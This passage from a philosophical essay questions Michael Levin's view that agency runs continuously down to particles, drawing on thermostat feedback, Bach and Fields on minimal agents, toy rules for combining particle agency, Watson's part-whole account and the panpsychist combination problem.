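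| k (watts per degree) | Room temperature (°C) | Share of the 7.5 degrees corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0% |
| 20 | 13.2 | 9% |
| 200 | 16.3 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 19.3 | 90% |

An engineer can increase k, the strength of the connection between the sensor and the heater, as gradually as they like, so no setting marks the point where serious control begins. But when k is zero, the sensor has no effect on the heater and the device corrects nothing, even though both parts are unchanged. Levin says that the parts of such a loop have to be "bound together into a functional unit".

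He could reply that k is rarely exactly zero in nature. A metal heating element conducts slightly better when it is cold, so an ordinary heater with no sensor gives very slightly more power in a colder room. But the heater has no setting that would keep the room at 18 degrees rather than 20, so it resembles the marble in the bowl more than the thermostat. Whether its response to cold counts as a trace of agency depends on what we require of a goal, and the smoothness of the series does not help us decide.

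### Continuity as the null hypothesis

Levin's main reply is that anyone who believes in sharp categories has to argue for them. In the Thought Economics interview, he says that evolution and embryonic development make a continuum the null hypothesis, the assumption to keep until there is evidence against it. But he also writes that his framework is compatible with the discovery of sharp transitions in consciousness, and suggests that someone with a radical brain-computer interface might one day undergo a change that convinced them it was not merely gradual.

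This is a reasonable default about jumps, but the claim that nothing has zero agency is a separate hypothesis. Levin's own default for the thermos flask is zero. If he treated particles the same way, they would have no agency until somebody found that describing their goals helped to predict or control them.

He does not want scientists always to start by assuming zero agency either. He rejects Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not explain behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one will do. In his view, overlooking real agency can be as harmful as imagining agency that isn't there, especially in medicine and ethics. His most consistent position would be to have no default about the amount of agency and to test each system.

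Levin's remarks in the interview also suggest that the continuum has a bottom. He says it extends far below networks of interacting genes. But he also says that at the lowest level of the cybernetic hierarchy, where mechanisms cannot even keep a quantity steady, "you really can say nothing knows anything". He may mean only that these mechanisms have no knowledge, and may think they still have a trace of agency. If so, he needs to say what that trace consists of, since it is not the feedback he elsewhere calls the minimal component of agency.

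### Bach and Fields on the smallest agents

In the conversation recorded for Thoughtforms Life, Levin asked Joscha Bach and the physicist Chris Fields how far these ideas apply to the smallest components of the world. Bach answered that the lowest level is "just mechanical". He compared particles to the whirlpools that appear when someone moves a hand through bathwater. Most of the waves die away, but a whirlpool lasts because its circular motion keeps it together, and forming one takes no intelligence.

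Bach thinks intelligence requires lasting particles that can join into structures with several stable states, and that these structures must exploit differences in energy, as living things do. He suspects the cell is the smallest such system, though not necessarily the simplest. A cell is so complicated that a huge storm system on Jupiter might conceivably have become intelligent before the first cell formed. To find out, he would simulate the storm over a very long time and see whether we could explain its behavior only by assuming it had memory and a model of the future.

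Fields agreed that planning for the future takes a certain amount of complexity, but would not say how much. He said that what looks like a simple particle to us might be "some kind of complicated mess" at its own scale, and that no existing technology could show whether such things interact in interesting ways there. He said the smallest system whose intelligence we can assess is probably a cell or a bounded set of coupled chemical pathways.

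The two answers are easy to confuse. Bach says there is a real zero, below the level of atoms and molecules. Fields describes a limit on what we can observe, which leaves the particle's actual value open. His answer is therefore compatible with his 2025 paper with Levin, which calls electrons "negligibly cognitive", but it gives no evidence that electrons are above zero.

Levin replied by describing droplets that are larger than a particle but much simpler than a cell. They are made of only three chemicals, but they move around a maze and join into larger structures. The researcher told him that these chemicals were practically the first ones tried, and Levin concluded that such abilities may be common. He also mentioned a system that constantly releases a substance that repels it. If the system gets stuck in a dead end, the repellent builds up until it drives the system out.

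This gets the system around an obstacle that would trap a droplet only following a gradient. But the repellent builds up wherever the system stays, so it would also drive the system away from the exit unless something stronger kept the system there. Levin also said researchers have no agreed criteria for what to look for when they disturb such systems.

Another of Levin's remarks in the conversation may support Bach. He said that embryos make mistakes and chemistry doesn't, because a mistake is a departure from a goal or from what someone expected. If having a goal of one's own means being able to fall short of it, a reaction that just "does what chemistry does" has no goal, however gradually embryos evolved from such reactions.

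### Why a rock might have less than its particles

Levin contrasts rocks, which merely pile particles together, with organisms, which amplify what the particles have. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead drew a similar contrast in 1933, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism*. He wrote that in lifeless matter the activities of the basic elements "thwart each other" and average out to almost nothing, while in living bodies they are coordinated.

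Neither of them gives a formula, but we can borrow some possible ones from magnetism. Suppose a rock and an organism each contain 10²⁴ particles, and each particle has one unit of agency, which we represent as an arrow. The rock's arrows point in random directions, and the organism's all point the same way.

| Rule of combination | Rock | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| Add the units and ignore direction | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
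| Add the arrows | About 10¹² | 10²⁴ |
| Average the arrows | About 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| Add the arrows, if the rock's cancel exactly in pairs | 0 | 10²⁴ |

Levin needs the organism to have far more agency than a particle, and he thinks the rock probably has less than a particle. Adding random arrows gives the rock a trillion times as much agency as a particle. Averaging them gives the rock less agency than a particle, but then the organism has no more than a particle either. Only the rule under which the arrows cancel almost exactly gives both results. If they cancel exactly, the rock has zero agency even though every particle in it has some.

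Even that rule is unsatisfactory, because it would give a whale far more agency than a person simply for being larger. It would also give a lot of agency to a bar magnet, whose atoms are lined up, and might do the same for a diamond, whose atoms are in almost perfect order. Levin and Resnik say a diamond has no intelligence at all. "Coordination" therefore has to mean something more specific than order.

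Chis-Ciure and Levin's measure of search efficiency, K, does not provide the missing rule. They show that K adds across the stages of a search if the stages are independent and the overall saving is the product of the separate savings. The savings from two tasks done one after the other do not multiply in this way. If blind search would take 100 steps on each task and the system takes 10, the totals are 200 and 20, so K for the pair is still 1, not 2. The parts of an organism, moreover, are not independent. Potter and Mitchell describe organisms, in Stuart Kauffman's phrase, as "Kantian wholes", whose parts exist for and by means of the whole.

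### Wholes that help their parts

Watson (2023) offers a more promising rule in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*. Watson asks whether the organisation of a whole lets its parts do better what they already tend to do. Parts often interfere with one another, and a system has more agency than its parts if it can resolve more of these conflicts than the parts would if each took the best immediate step.

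Suppose four cells can each have a high or a low voltage. Cells 1 and 2 tend strongly to match, as do cells 3 and 4. Cells 1 and 3 tend weakly to match, as do cells 2 and 4. Each match scores 3 points if the tendency is strong and 1 if it is weak, so the maximum score is 8. With cells 1 and 2 high and 3 and 4 low, the system scores 6. If any one cell switches alone, the score falls to 4. But if cells 3 and 4 switch one after the other, the score falls to 4 and then rises to 8. If experience had changed the group's connections so that cells 3 and 4 switched together, the group would satisfy its cells' tendencies better than the cells could by acting separately.

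Watson requires the improvement to come from information about the particular problem and not just from random disturbances. This excludes some rocks that might otherwise pass. When a molten mineral cools slowly, its atoms can settle into a crystal, which has less energy than the glass that would form if the mineral cooled fast. But the atoms reach this better arrangement through random thermal motion.

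A ball with momentum is a borderline case. If it rolls over a small bump into a deeper hollow, its speed has in effect carried a little information about the slope behind it. Watson says this comes very close to no agency at all. A ball in thick oil, which stops in the nearest hollow, lacks even this advantage. The scale is therefore gradual but still has a zero, where a system's internal state makes it no better at resolving its conflicts.

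However, this zero is relative to the parts. Watson deliberately sets aside the question of an absolute threshold, and has to assume the parts' goals before comparing the whole with them. We could use the rule to establish that an organism has more agency than its cells, but not whether the cells, or the particles inside them, have any.

The same limit applies to Levin's best-developed account of amplification. Levin argues that gap junctions turn cells with small goals into tissues with larger ones. Connected cells share signals so directly that one cannot harm its neighbour without affecting itself. Together they can measure and correct things too large for a single cell to detect. When surgeons transplant a salamander's limb, for example, its cells adjust the number of fingers to suit the new position. When the connections close, as happens in cancer, cells return to goals on their own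 scale. Researchers prevented tumours in tadpoles by controlling the cells' voltage, even though the cells still carried a strong cancer-causing gene.

These experiments are good evidence that organisation can enlarge goals. But the process starts with cells that already regulate themselves, and it depends on channels that connect the insides of those cells. As far as physicists know, electrons have no insides to connect and no setpoints to share. The experiments therefore do not show that cells get their agency by amplifying something in their particles.

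### The combination problem

Panpsychists face a similar difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a panpsychist can hold that a rock's fundamental parts have mental properties without holding that the rock has a mind. But they then have to explain how tiny minds combine into a single larger one, such as a person's. PhilPapers' *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* calls this the most pressing problem for the view, because it threatens whatever advantage panpsychism had over its rivals. William James raised an early version of it in 1890 against what he called the "mind dust" theory. The Brains Blog's *4. Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* describes it as "a combination of problems" because it now has so many versions.

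Panpsychists have two main kinds of answer. Constitutive panpsychists say a person's consciousness consists in the consciousness of smaller things, just as a party consists in people dancing and drinking. Emergentists say the smaller minds cause a new one to exist. Levin could say either about agency. He also distinguishes his view from other forms of panpsychism by insisting that physical structure matters and that mind is not simply built into everything.

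Many panpsychists think that experience could never come from parts with no experience at all, so they attribute a little of it to particles. Agency doesn't give us the same reason to attribute any to particles, because the pursuit of a goal can come from parts that pursue nothing. Control theory explains how a thermostat's sensor and heater together pursue the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, though neither pursues it alone.
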